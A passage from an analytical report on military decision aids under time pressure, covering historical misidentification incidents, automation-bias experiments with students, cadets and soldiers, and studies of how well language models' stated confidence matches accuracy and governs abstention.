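Most of the new flags will probably be false alarms, for the same reason as in the Patriot example. Suppose ten entries in a list of 1,000 are out of date, and the software flags nine of those along with 5 percent of the sound ones. Analysts then get about 59 flags, 50 of them mistaken. At ten minutes each, checking them takes roughly ten hours, or one hour for ten people. For fixed sites this is a small burden. A false alarm about an old record only takes up an analyst's time, while one from Patriot can bring down an aircraft. The main danger is that analysts who dismiss 50 flags out of 59 will start dismissing them all.

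Maven still can't correct the official database. Analysts can resolve a flag in Maven but leave the old entry in the database for the next person or system that reads it. Some defence officials still worry that bad intelligence will lead to another such strike.

### Which decisions needed a faster answer

| | What the system displayed | What it left out | Time available | Check that could have caught the error |
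|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Height, speed, Mode III code | Whether the aircraft was climbing | 3 min 40 s | Reading the altitude twice |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | How weak the evidence was | About 1 min | Call to a unit with a wider view |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Interference; the effect of readying the launchers | Very short | Second radar |
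| Gettysburg, 2024 | Cruise missile | The failed IFF | Probably under 1 min; weeks to report the fault | Testing IFF; agreeing landing times |
| Minab, 2026 | Military facility, according to the database | The 2019 note; the building's current use | 24 to 48 hours for the last review; years before that | New image or web search |

None of these errors came from an answer that arrived too late. The air defence crews still had to act fast. Patriot's nine engagements of real missiles depended on speed, and the Gettysburg was defending a carrier group under attack. An aid that withheld its answer for several minutes would have been useless to either crew. They needed a fast answer that already took the state of the equipment into account, so somebody had to check the equipment before the attack.

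A warning about missing evidence would have helped most in Minab and on the Gettysburg, where people had already discovered the problem but the information didn't reach those who decided. Withholding the label might also have worked in Minab. If an aid gave no label for any building without a recent image, someone would have had to get a new image, and a fixed site didn't require an answer that morning.

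The Vincennes case is different because the evidence was complete enough. A small arrow beside the contact, showing that it was climbing, might have helped more than any statement of doubt. A probability alone would not have prevented the shot at the F/A-18 either, because the tactical director wasn't trying to fire. He needed a warning that his order would launch a missile.

Two more recent events can't yet be added to the table. F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait in March 2026, and an F-16 was shot down that December. Until investigators establish what the crews knew and how long they had, neither event is evidence for or against giving faster answers.

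### What a list of disasters leaves out

These cases are on the list because people died or nearly died, so they can help show how a decision fails but are poor evidence of how often haste causes failure. If commanders rushed nine decisions in ten and haste made no difference to the error rate, nine disasters in ten would still involve a rushed decision. To learn whether haste matters, a researcher would need the error rate among unhurried decisions, which a list of disasters doesn't contain.

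A list of mistaken attacks also leaves out the harm from waiting. In May 1987, fourteen months before the Vincennes fired, an Iraqi jet approached the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew tracked it but didn't fire. The jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. A reader who knew only that case might conclude that crews should shoot sooner.

Hindsight also distorts these cases. Investigators who start from a disaster can nearly always find a warning that somebody missed, such as the altitude reading on the Vincennes or the analyst's note about the school. Similar warnings presumably come before many decisions that end well, but nobody writes reports about those decisions. A flag that would have prevented one disaster might also have delayed many sound decisions, and these cases can't show how many.

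Some errors are never counted because no one notices them. The world learned about the Minab strike within hours because the building was full of children. A missile strike based on a similarly outdated record may go unnoticed if it destroys an empty warehouse. Shabibi's count of strikes in Somalia avoids part of this problem by including those that harmed no civilians.

Lewis told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its operations can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Such an assessment would have to cover ordinary strikes and record how long the staff had for each one, which checks they skipped and what later imagery showed. The military could then compare checked and unchecked strikes on similar targets.

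## Whether people under time pressure heed a machine's doubts

A flag on doubtful advice is useful only if the officer acts on it. Accident reports can't show how often officers do, because they cover only the failures. Experiments can, because the researcher decides which advice is wrong and can change the display while keeping the task the same. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1990s, mostly on students and pilots, and two teams have recently tested cadets and soldiers.

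### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students use a basic flight simulator. Each student kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red. A gauge the student missed returned to normal after ten seconds. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students were told that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right, so they could check any prompt by looking at another corner of the screen.

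The aid worked properly on 88 of the 100 events, gave no prompt on six and gave a wrong prompt on another six. Skitka gives the detailed results in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, or 65 percent, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Psychologists call following a wrong prompt an error of commission, and failing to notice something because the machine didn't report it an error of omission. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent, compared with 0.18, or 3 percent, for students without it.

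In the 1999 paper, students with the aid did better over all 100 events than students without it. The abstract's claim that people without the aid outperformed those who had it is true of the events where the aid failed.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events where the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
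| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Compared with working unaided, people gave about 0.13 more correct responses per event when the aid worked properly and about 0.52 fewer when it failed. At those rates, people would do better without the aid if it failed on more than about one event in five. This estimate assumes that people would be no more careful with a worse aid and that all errors matter equally. If one kind of error can kill the people in a clinic, the aid may do more harm than good at a much lower failure rate.

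Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

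### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, present what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point classified pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They did five untimed practice rounds, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

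Each cadet answered first. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change the answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested under these conditions or as still in testing. Chance determined whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger with some university education, drawn from a 2022 survey in nine countries that had used the same task.

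| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of the easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer after advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
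| Changed their answer after advice from an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians, in 3.9 percent of the rounds counted compared with 9.0 percent. These figures understate the risk because the advice was correct in about half of those rounds. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, and estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

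Kahn and colleagues' measure of algorithm aversion is doubtful. It counts the rounds in which people didn't switch to correct advice, about 45 percent in both groups. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four rounds out of nine had AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with advice. The published count covers 516, so it seems to include rounds where the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, which left nothing to change. Since only half the rounds had correct advice, 45 percent is close to the highest figure possible.

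The practice scores allow a rough correction. If people were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets turned down correct advice in about half of the rounds where their own answer was wrong, and civilians did so in about four-fifths. That would make the cadets better than the civilians at both rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice. These figures are estimates, because people were probably less accurate with a clock running. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

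The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between them. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made almost no difference to the cadets. The effect of the testing descriptions is encouraging for anyone designing flags, because a few words changed what the cadets did in a short exercise. But those words described the adviser in general and gave no information about the particular aircraft. The well-tested adviser was also no more accurate than the other, so the experiment can't show that heeding the description improved anyone's answers.

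Several things limit how far these results apply to officers at war. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, and earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of a course. They took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar. They were also much better at recognising aircraft to begin with, as the civilians' 52 percent in practice was barely above guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and the gap remained, but they can't say whether West Point's training caused it. They also report two sets of overall switching rates, 6.5 and 11.6 percent in the text and 14 and 23 percent in the summary statistics, without explaining the difference. The comparisons between groups are therefore safer to use than the exact levels.

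### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, a larger study published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments in which researchers rebuilt the interface of a real targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants trusted the AI less than they trusted people and were averse to its recommendations, especially when a strike risked heavy civilian harm. Explanations in the interface reduced this aversion and, the researchers conclude, led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

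A reader's comment on *AI for Military Support*, a post on Schneier's security blog (2026), gives details from the paper. Both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second displayed three pieces of source data with each proposed strike. According to the comment, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, the same display will lead to different decisions depending on who is on duty.

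This is probably the same experiment by Shereshevsky and two colleagues cited earlier as an argument against bare answers, so it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* lists Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler as leaders of a project with the same design.

Reluctance to approve a strike is a mistake only if the AI's recommendation is at least as good as the human analyst's. An officer who hesitates because many civilians are nearby and the machine has given no reasons may be doing what the law of war requires. The effect of explanations is also hard to judge from approval rates. Three pieces of source data could help an officer recognise a sound recommendation, but they could also make an unsound one look well supported. To distinguish these two effects,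 an experiment has to include wrong recommendations and count how many of them people catch.

The higher stakes may explain why the Israeli participants preferred human advice while the cadets treated both advisers alike. The Israeli participants had to imagine approving a strike that might kill civilians, while the cadets lost nothing by misjudging a wing tip.

### What a countdown changes

All the test rounds at West Point were timed, so they can't show the effect of time pressure. To measure it, the same people have to do the same task with and without a deadline. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 28 pathology staff, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience.

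The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They worked alone and, two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. They recorded automation bias when someone who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

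That happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7 percent. It was equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 cases in 280 each. But in those cases the average estimate was 27.8 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

The difference in severity is less certain than it sounds. Rosbach and colleagues didn't test it statistically, and the errors varied widely within each set of 19. If the countdown had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The evidence that people relied more on the AI when hurried is better. Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's figure and 1 means adopting it. This is a small change. A pathologist whose own estimate was 20 percent and who saw an AI estimate of 40 percent would give a final answer of 30.8 percent instead of 29.6.

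Relying on the AI also helped on average. Without the countdown, people were off by 13.6 points alone and 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, they were off by 15.3 alone and 12.2 with the AI. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because everyone did the AI round second. The gain was less clear when an answer had to fall on one side of the 25 percent line, because the AI's advice led people to correct 29 wrong answers but change 38 right answers to wrong ones. A firing threshold works in a similar way, so an aid that improves the average estimate could still lead to more wrong decisions.

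These results are also relevant to Dorsey's worry that an early estimate anchors a commander's later judgment. When Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final answers, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the person's own earlier estimate 0.55. Moving about halfway towards independent advice can be rational, but people still moved towards the AI's figure when it was poor, although less strongly. An officer who sees "70 percent" will probably find it hard to disregard, even with good reason to think it wrong.

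Earlier studies disagree about how deadlines affect reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study that found people relied on it more when time was short and another that found they relied on it less. In a third, time limits made it harder for people predicting students' grades to move away from an AI's estimate. The results may differ because using the advice saves time in some tasks but not in others. A hurried person may accept a number that replaces a long calculation but ignore a recommendation that takes longer to read than the image itself.

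### Does it help to show how sure the aid is?

Armed forces have long had this problem with identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, where a missing reply doesn't prove that a target is hostile. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) found that people in a simulated combat identification task relied on an identification device more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was.

A display that changes from case to case can also show which answers are weak, but results for such displays are mixed. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reviews several. In one experiment, McGuirl and Sarter showed pilots how confident an aid was in its advice about ice on the aircraft. These pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But many did the opposite of what the aid advised whenever its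 confidence was low, even though low-confidence advice was sometimes right.

Reversing an aid's low-confidence answers can lead to more errors than following them. Suppose an aid gives 20 low-confidence answers to yes-or-no questions and 12 are right. Someone who follows them all gets 12 right, and someone who reverses them all gets eight. Low confidence is a reason to check an answer, but it doesn't mean the opposite answer is more likely to be right.

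Alarms with three levels, such as "OK", "potentially too high" and "too high", have worked better than alarms with two. But when Bartlett and McCarley tried a numeric rating, odds such as 39 to 1, and a percentage in a task where people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots, none of these improved people's use of the aid.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested 131 students, who had to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions while a screen showed the time remaining. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time. For about half the students, the aid also reported whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

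The students did use the confidence labels. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, took longer and found the work harder. The gains and losses cancelled out, so students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who didn't.

Showing the aid's reasoning did help. In half the missions, every student saw how the aid had made its calculations, which conditions it had included, such as weather or terrain, and how they were predicted to affect each vehicle. In those missions, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. They could compare the aid's reasons with the map and notice that it had left something out, whereas the word "somewhat" didn't show them where to look.

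Showing an aid's reasoning can also make people accept its advice too readily. In two earlier studies by members of the same team, it improved accuracy mainly because people accepted more of the correct advice, but it also made them more inclined to agree with the aid overall. Tatasciore and colleagues cite another experiment in which it made people worse at telling correct advice from incorrect. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants learned beforehand that an aid was either "highly" or "only reasonably" reliable. Seeing its reasoning helped them catch more of its errors when they expected it to make some. It didn't stop them from accepting wrong advice from the highly reliable aid, perhaps because they hadn't examined the reasoning closely.

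An aid may also fail only in certain conditions, and users need to learn which. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope with an aid that was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Meaningful communication helped them match their trust to the aid's performance, but giving the aid superficial human features did not. A warning that the aid was unreliable in fog would have helped the students decide when to ignore it, while an overall accuracy figure of 50 percent would have been almost useless to them.

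Most of these participants were students, who stood to lose at most a small bonus for a wrong choice. One small experiment, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, had twelve infantry soldiers make hurried shooting decisions while visibility varied. Using an identification device did not meaningfully slow their reactions. A very simple check may therefore fit into even a few seconds, but a device's response to a query is much easier to read than a paragraph about sources.

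### Why cautious users can still miss a disaster

Cadets rarely followed wrong advice and Israeli personnel were wary of AI, but Patriot crews trusted their system and Central Command staff relied on Maven. These findings are compatible because the experiments lacked several conditions present in the accidents.

Both military experiments gave people a recommendation to accept or reject, but in Minab and on the Gettysburg, much of the trouble came from a warning that never appeared. Kahn and colleagues couldn't test the effect of a missing warning, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Of the experiments here, Skitka and colleagues measured it most directly and found that having an aid raised the share of missed events from 3 to 41 percent. A soldier who is good at questioning recommendations may still not think to ask whether a warning is missing.

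It is often reasonable not to recheck what a machine hasn't flagged. In the earlier example, the software caught nine of the ten outdated entries in a list of 1,000 targets. An entry without a flag then has only about a 0.1 percent chance of being out of date, so rechecking it is rarely worth the time. If the software never ran the comparison, the chance is 1 percent, but the screen looks the same. Alberdi et al. (2009), in a review of errors with alerting systems, object to the term "over-reliance" because it can lead organisations to respond with training and new procedures, which don't address all the causes. In this example the cause is the display, and even more careful staff couldn't tell from it whether the comparison had run.

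The West Point cadets also answered before any advice appeared, which may have protected them from bad advice. Someone who has already studied the wing tip has grounds for disagreeing. A Maven user first sees the target with a yellow box around it. In the flight simulator, students could act on a prompt without forming their own view, and they followed 65 percent of the wrong prompts. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but answering first may account for part of the gap between 65 percent and the cadets' 8.3 percent. For the same reason, Talbert wants analysts to record their own judgment before they see the software's probability.

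Military software is also right far more often than the advice at West Point, about half of which was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. After a few hundred correct labels, an analyst has learned that checking is usually wasted effort. That fits the artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". A 12-minute survey is too short to produce this habit.

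Survey respondents also have no superior who counts targets. One reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the Israeli personnel behaved differently because researchers were watching, given the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues add that standard procedures could instruct soldiers to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. An experiment on individuals would not detect that fault, because it would lie with the organisation.

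Even cautious users will make some mistakes when there are enough targets. If an aid mislabelled 130 of 13,000 targets and officers accepted wrong advice as often as the cadets did, they would approve about 11 of the mislabelled targets. The public would learn of a disaster even if each officer had an excellent record.

Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of the opposite error, in which a crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, but the Navy's investigation did not conclude that this happened. The accidents therefore include several cases of people trusting a machine too much and no clear case of a crew rejecting good advice. That may only reflect which cases get investigated.

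### The flag with the best evidence

The easiest flag to add is a permanent reminder to check, and the best test of it found no benefit. In a second experiment, Skitka and her colleagues had 144 students do the flight task, some alone and some in pairs. Half of them saw the word "Verify" beside every prompt. This didn't reduce errors of either kind, and neither did adding a second crew member or telling people they must verify.

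Explaining automation bias to people beforehand made them less likely to follow wrong prompts. Students who had learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But Skitka found that the explanation made no difference to how many unannounced events people missed. Training therefore can't be the main defence against a missing warning.

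Showing a warning where the aid would otherwise show nothing looks more promising. In the first experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 94 percent of the events it handled properly but noticed only 59 percent of those it didn't announce. When nobody has compared a building with recent imagery, an aid should display "no image since 2019" rather than leave the space blank, so that the officer has something to respond to.

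The evidence for showing a percentage is weaker. A percentage can make people more careful with doubtful answers, and the threshold rule needs one, but it didn't improve decisions in the experiments by Bartlett and McCarley. The labels in the vehicle experiment didn't improve decisions either. If the aid displays a number, it should show the reason for the doubt beside it.

The evidence therefore best supports a flag that states briefly and specifically what the answer is based on. For the vehicle in the walled yard, that means "one minute of video, site file two years old, no radar pass", with "70 percent" as a supplement. The students choosing vehicles became both faster and more accurate when they could see the aid's reasoning, and the Israeli personnel became less averse to AI advice when they received explanations. Because reasons can also make people too ready to agree, the flag should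 show missing evidence at least as prominently as supporting evidence.

None of these experiments tested that exact flag on officers with a deadline. A research team could adapt the search task in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, in which users choose between an automated cue and a human commander's cue that is always right but arrives five seconds late. The screen can show how many sensors the automated cue draws on and how old the data are. The team could recruit officers and deliberately leave out some warnings to measure whether people wait when the evidence is weak and act when it is good.

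## Whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted

The threshold rule works only if the aid's probabilities are accurate. Researchers have measured this accuracy in language models, mostly with questions about trivia, mathematics and science.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose an aid identifies 100 vehicles as launchers, each with 90 percent confidence, and later imagery shows that 70 of them were. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap. A researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its share of right answers, and weights the differences by group size:

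ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |share right in group k − average confidence in group k|

N is the number of answers, and n_k is the number in group k. All 100 answers here fall into one group, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

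Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Each of the 70 right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average, which is the Brier score, is 0.25. Lower is better. If the aid had stated 70 percent confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.21.

If 70 of 100 vehicles are launchers, an aid that gives every vehicle a 70 percent chance of being one is perfectly calibrated. It is also nearly useless, because it gives the same number for an obvious launcher and an obvious crane. A better aid might give 95 percent for 60 of the vehicles, 50 percent for 20 and 15 percent for the last 20, with 57, 10 and 3 launchers in those groups. It is just as well calibrated, but it also separates likely launchers from unlikely ones. AUROC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen launcher has a higher stated probability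 than a randomly chosen harmless vehicle, counting ties as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| 100 vehicles, 70 of them launchers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every vehicle | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 70% for every vehicle | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 95%, 50% or 15% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 10 |

The last column assumes a loss of 100 for either mistake and 20 for a perfect check, so the officer should check before deciding when the aid's stated confidence is between 20 and 80 percent. With the overconfident aid, the officer fires at everything and hits 30 harmless vehicles. With the aid that always gives 70 percent, the officer checks all 100 vehicles. With the aid that separates hostile from harmless vehicles, the officer checks only 20, and the average loss is half that of the 70 percent aid. A military that asks a supplier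 only for the calibration error can't distinguish the last two aids.

### Getting a number from a language model

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes these probabilities as the only confidence signal built into the model. A developer can read them, but an officer sees only the finished text.

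Token probabilities work best on multiple-choice questions, where the probability of the letter B is the model's confidence in option B. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports that they match accuracy much less well when the model writes freely. One reason is that the model divides its probability between phrases that may mean the same thing in a report, such as "missile launcher" and "launch vehicle". Intelligence summaries are free text, so a developer may prefer a variant called P(True), in which the developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true and reads the probability of "True".

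Another method is to ask the model the same question several times. If eight out of ten answers agree, the developer reports 80 percent confidence. This takes ten times the computing, though the runs can happen in parallel. The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

No method of judging whether a model's answer is correct has proved clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared several methods using GPT-4.1 mini on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement between repeated answers had the strongest correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence was best for choosing which answers to withhold. With so few questions, chance could explain all of these differences. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the model gave a usable confidence figure only three times.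 Those figures averaged 92 percent, although the model got nearly all the problems wrong. None of the methods was reliable enough to be the only basis for withholding an answer.

Larger comparisons also conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the apparent winner can depend on which measure researchers use, even when the answers are the same.

Small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state nearly maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time whether they are right or wrong, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). Their token probabilities distinguish right from wrong answers better. A ship that has lost its communications may have to run a small model on board, so the model's developers should calculate the displayed confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model to state it.

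### Do models withhold when their confidence is low?

A model could have an accurate internal estimate of its confidence and still answer every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this estimate affects the decision to answer. GPT-4o and three other models first had to choose among four options on each of 1,000 factual questions, and the researchers recorded the token probabilities. The models then got the same questions with a fifth option to withhold an answer. The researchers warned them that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

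GPT-4o's raw probabilities were far too extreme. After rescaling based on 1,000 other questions, their calibration error was only 0.046 and their AUROC was 0.90.

| GPT-4o, per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 637 | 363 | not allowed |
| Could withhold | 300 | 134 | 566 |

Low confidence predicted that GPT-4o would withhold an answer much better than question difficulty did. The team measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o got a question right over 20 runs with the options in different orders. In a statistical model that included confidence, difficulty, and measures of the question's wording and topic, confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any other factor. Raising confidence by ten percentage points made GPT-4o about 12 percentage points less likely to withhold an answer.

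At a confidence of about 77 percent, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or withhold. The change around that point was gradual. On the fitted curve, the model still withholds a little over a quarter of its answers at 97 percent confidence and gives a little over a quarter of them at 57 percent. This helps explain why withholding removed more right answers (337) than wrong ones (229) and raised accuracy on the questions it answered only from 64 to 69 percent. That trade-off is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least about one and a half times as harmful as a missing right one.

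The 77 percent also applies only to the rescaled numbers. If the three rejected options share the remaining probability equally, 77 percent corresponds to a raw probability of about 99.98 percent. A developer who set a cutoff of 77 percent on the raw numbers would let almost every answer through.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes a model to give or withhold an answer, using Gemma 3, a Google model whose internal workings are open to researchers. They found a pattern of activity that differed between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added or subtracted it while the model worked. The model withheld its answer 66.5 percent of the time at the lowest setting and 7 percent at the highest. Most of the effect came through changes in confidence, which is good evidence that the confidence signal drives whether that model answers.

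The models followed explicit limits less well. When GPT-4o was told to answer if its confidence was above 46 percent, it still withheld an answer half the time at 80 percent confidence. Gemma 3 hardly withheld at all under the wording that worked for GPT-4o, so the team tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most withholding at the highest limit. They also excluded a Llama model from the analysis because it withheld only 4 percent of the time. The results therefore describe models that withhold fairly readily, on four-option trivia questions.

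### What newer models do when mistakes become costly

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. A right answer earned one point, withholding earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost a penalty λ that the prompt stated, from 0.1 to 100 points. A model that wants the best average score should answer only when its confidence is at least

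λ / (1 + λ)

When the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91 percent confident, the same threshold as for firing when the target might be an ambulance. The models answered almost every question even at a penalty of 100, where the threshold is 99 percent. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The models' stated confidence also stayed the same as the penalty rose. It should, because the probability that a vehicle is a launcher doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be. But the models failed to compare that probability with the limit. Wang and colleagues therefore made the comparison outside the model, keeping an answer only if the stated confidence was high enough.

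| Very hard academic questions, penalties of 10 or more | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score with the model's own choices | Score with an outside limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning mode | 76% | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 0.84 | −0.85 | −0.17 |

The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and a model that withheld every answer would score zero. The outside limit helped all ten models, but they all still scored below zero because their confidence was so inflated that too many wrong answers passed. These were some of the hardest questions available, and models improve quickly, so an aid built on a late-2026 model could do much better, though its developers would have to measure whether it does.

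Wording may explain much of the difference between these models and GPT-4o, whose instructions included "It's better to be safe than sorry." *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) measured the effect of wording on 12 versions of four small open models. At a required confidence of 75 percent, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" increased the share of answers withheld from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 percent lowered the share withheld by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

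Even telling the models how likely an answer was to be right barely helped them follow the limit. When Moon showed them a candidate answer with that probability and asked whether to give it, they scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the limit and 1 means following it exactly. Larger models respond more to the limit. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models withheld more answers as the limit rose, though at limits of 75 and 90 percent all four would still have scored better by answering nothing.

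An aid that often withholds answers may only be reacting to a phrase in its instructions. Headquarters should keep its limits in ordinary software, which can compare two numbers without error, and use the language model only for the estimate.

### When the reasoning is cut short

Recent models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a deadline can interrupt it. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model attempted 1,319 school mathematics problems with a limit of 512 tokens. It got 99.0 percent right when it finished in time and 31.8 percent when the limit cut it off. Harder problems need longer reasoning, so some of that gap would exist without any limit.

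Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, removed that problem by comparing early and final answers to the same questions. They saved 684 chains of reasoning from two small models and asked for an answer at regular points along each one. The first time several consecutive answers agreed, the shared answer was right only 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 85.2 percent for the answer after the full chain. In half the cases, this first agreement came within the first tenth of the chain.

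The early answers agree because they all come from one unfinished chain of reasoning and repeat the same mistake, so a hurried developer could easily take their agreement for confidence. Asking for the answer in different words produced a different answer 54 percent of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16 percent of the time near the end. Asking the question several times from scratch is a better test because each run can make different mistakes.

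Stopping early can work with a better signal. Mo and colleagues also tested DEER, which checks the model's confidence in a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning. It used 28 percent fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) found in *Is That Your Final Answer?* that two models became more confident in their right answers as they reasoned for longer. With little time and a high confidence threshold for answering, the models gave few answers but got most of those right. A decision aid should behave this way under a deadline, though the test had only 30 mathematics problems.

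More reasoning doesn't always help. In *Don't Think Twice!* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident climate experts were in various statements. Its accuracy rose from 41.7 to 45.0 percent with a little reasoning, fell to 35.7 percent with more, and returned to 41.7 percent at the maximum. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), Hiremath and Hiremath argue that long reasoning makes models overconfident, but their figures conflict. They report a calibration error as low as 0.015 alongside average overconfidence above 0.25, and by definition calibration error can't be smaller than the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

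Urgent wording seems to do less harm than a hard limit. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that models wrote shorter answers when the prompt expressed urgency, with almost no loss of accuracy on easier questions. Five of six models improved on a hard science test. Typing "I need this now" may therefore be harmless if the model can still finish its answer.

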